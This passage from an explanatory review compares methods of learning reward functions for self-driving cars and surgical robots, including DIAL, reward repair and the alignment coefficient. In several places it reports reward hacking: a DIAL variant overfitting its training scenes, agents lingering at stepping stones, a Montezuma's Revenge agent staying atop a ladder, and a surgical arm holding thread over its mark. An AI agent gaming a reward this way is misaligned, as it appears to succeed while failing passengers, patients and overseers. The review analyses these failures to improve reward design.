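Here $y_p$ is the rating of path $p$, and $d_p$ is 1 inside that path's box and falls towards 0 outside it. Suppose the ratings are 10, 8 and 4. Under the original score, an agent that matches only the second path gets 8, compared with 10 for matching only the first, so it gives up little by taking the easier option. Under the new reward, it gets 2.6 instead of 5.8.

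DIAL raised the score from 7.681 (given elsewhere in the paper as 7.696) to 8.211 on 100 scenes that the agent had not trained on. More than half of this gain came from another part of the method, which makes the agent try eight kinds of manoeuvre in every scene, such as turning, changing lanes and slowing down. With the original reward, that part raised the score to 7.990. Adding only the extra checks to the reward gave 7.965, which is no improvement, while changing only how the reward combines the paths gave 8.147. The researchers also used the 100 scenes to pick the best version of the agent from training, so the final score is probably somewhat too high.

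One variant tried only the manoeuvre it predicted for each scene. Its score on the 338 training scenes kept rising, reaching 8.156, while its score on the other 100 scenes fell. Lu and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, though with so few training scenes it could also be memorisation. The reported results can't show whether DIAL closed the loopholes, because they use the original score, which ignores everything between the two checks.

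The results show that an agent can learn from ratings to choose paths that raters prefer in unfamiliar scenes. They are much weaker evidence of what passengers would prefer, because no one rode in the car and the raters graded lines drawn on a recording. The raters' criteria covered unnecessary braking but not whether a passenger would feel safe. The agent's score of 8.211 therefore doesn't show that passengers would prefer it to the recorded human driving, which scored 8.13 on the full set of rated scenes. Because scores have a floor of 4, a path that hits a pedestrian can also score the same as a harmless wrong turn.

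### Clips and consequences

People who compare short clips can judge only what the clips show. Waymo's raters could see how each path would fit the recorded movements of other road users, but not how those road users would have reacted to it, such as by braking if the car cut in. Five seconds is also too short to show that overtaking has left the car in the wrong lane for its exit.

Longer clips help with some of this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole trajectories, and a simulator with reactive traffic would show how other drivers respond. But a choice between two complete drives, like a passenger's rating of a whole trip, doesn't show which decisions mattered, so learning takes more comparisons. In surgery, even a clip of the entire operation won't show the patient's recovery.

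Another approach is to measure people's reactions during the drive. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded the brain activity of people driving in a virtual-reality simulator, where the car ahead sometimes braked without warning. They trained a network to predict from the view of the road whether a scene would produce a strong brain response, and subtracted its prediction from the agent's reward. The agent became better at avoiding collisions, and it needed no brain recordings once the network was trained. The data came from only 20 people, after the researchers excluded 12 others for motion sickness or lack of engagement. A strong response also marks surprise, which can occur without danger or displeasure.

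### Means and ends

Someone comparing clips of taxi rides may well prefer a clip of the car pulling up at the destination to one of it still on the motorway. Nothing good has happened yet in the first clip, but the passenger is about to get out. The usual method of learning a reward from such comparisons assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward, so it awards points for pulling up. An agent could then collect those points indefinitely by creeping along the kerb without ever letting the passenger out.

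*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can do harm. In the paper's example, a goal is worth $M$ points, and the agent loses 1 point for each step it spends on a stepping stone next to the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to a neutral state, where it has only a small chance at each step of getting back to the stepping stone.

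Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the chance is 1 in 100. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or just under 1 point per step. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the stepping stone 5 points instead of −1. The agent stays on the stepping stone forever, because staying earns 5 points per step and completing the cycle earns only about 1. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

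They also prove that if people compare single steps from the same situation and choose by how well things are likely to go afterwards, the usual method learns only those expectations and none of the true reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. A similar failure occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The simulated surgical arm that held its loop of thread over the mark had the same incentive, though a person had written its reward.

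The confusion does serious harm only when the agent can't return to the goal often and can linger at a stepping stone. A taxi ride meets the first condition, because arriving ends it. A designer can remove the second by rewarding each stretch of road only once, as CaRL does. Comparing complete trajectories also helps, because no future rewards are left to anticipate at the end. A third option is to change the formula so that each choice depends on the reward in the clip plus the later reward the person expects. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will perfectly separate reward from expected future reward, and in their example even a slight mixture of the two causes the failure.

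### Nothing to check the result against

Outside a simulation, nobody can compare a learned reward with the true one, because if the true reward were available there would be no need to learn it. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents in the insulin simulation on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, the agents' true performance eventually fell. They could see the fall because the simulation has a known true reward, whereas a hospital would see only that the return on the repaired reward was rising.

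A reward written by hand has no ground truth either, but people can read it. They can work out from the formula how many crashes it allows, which they can't do by reading a neural network's parameters. A designer can still run the same tests on a learned reward, by using it to score a parked car, a successful trip and a crash, then calculating the indifference point from the three returns. Reward repair makes this easier because it keeps the written formula separate from the correction, so the designer can check where the correction is large.

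The designer can also check the reward by computing the alignment coefficient on comparisons that were kept out of the learning. This can reveal that the reward has memorised its training examples, but not that the raters consistently make the same mistake. Detecting that requires other evidence, such as injuries, complaints or whether passengers come back.

### What each method costs

| Method | What people supply | Where researchers tested it | People in the test |
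|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | One written reward and its training setting | Grid with lava | None |
| Assisted reward design | A revised reward for each proposed scene | Simplified lane merge | 14 robotics experts |
| Reward repair | A written reward, a reference policy and choices between whole runs | Four simulations, one of them traffic | None |
| Alignment coefficient | Choices between pairs of runs | Landing and racing games, hunger-and-thirst task | 11 practitioners in each of two studies |
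| Training on ratings (DIAL) | Up to three rated paths per scene | Recorded road scenes | Trained raters |

The alignment coefficient is the easiest to try, since 148 choices were enough for the landing game and no agent has to be trained before the check. Inverse reward design needs even less human input but much more computation, and it has the weakest evidence for driving. Reward repair looks like the best fit for an agent that already misbehaves. Most of the work is in retraining the agent and collecting new choices every round, and nobody has yet shown how well the method works when real people make mistakes.

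DIAL has the most realistic scenes and needed about 1,300 rated paths, which a car company could feasibly collect. The same number would be harder to obtain in surgery, where only surgeons can judge the work. A surgical team could need fewer comparisons if it used a policy that copies surgeons as the safe reference and asked for comparisons only where the trained agent departs from it.
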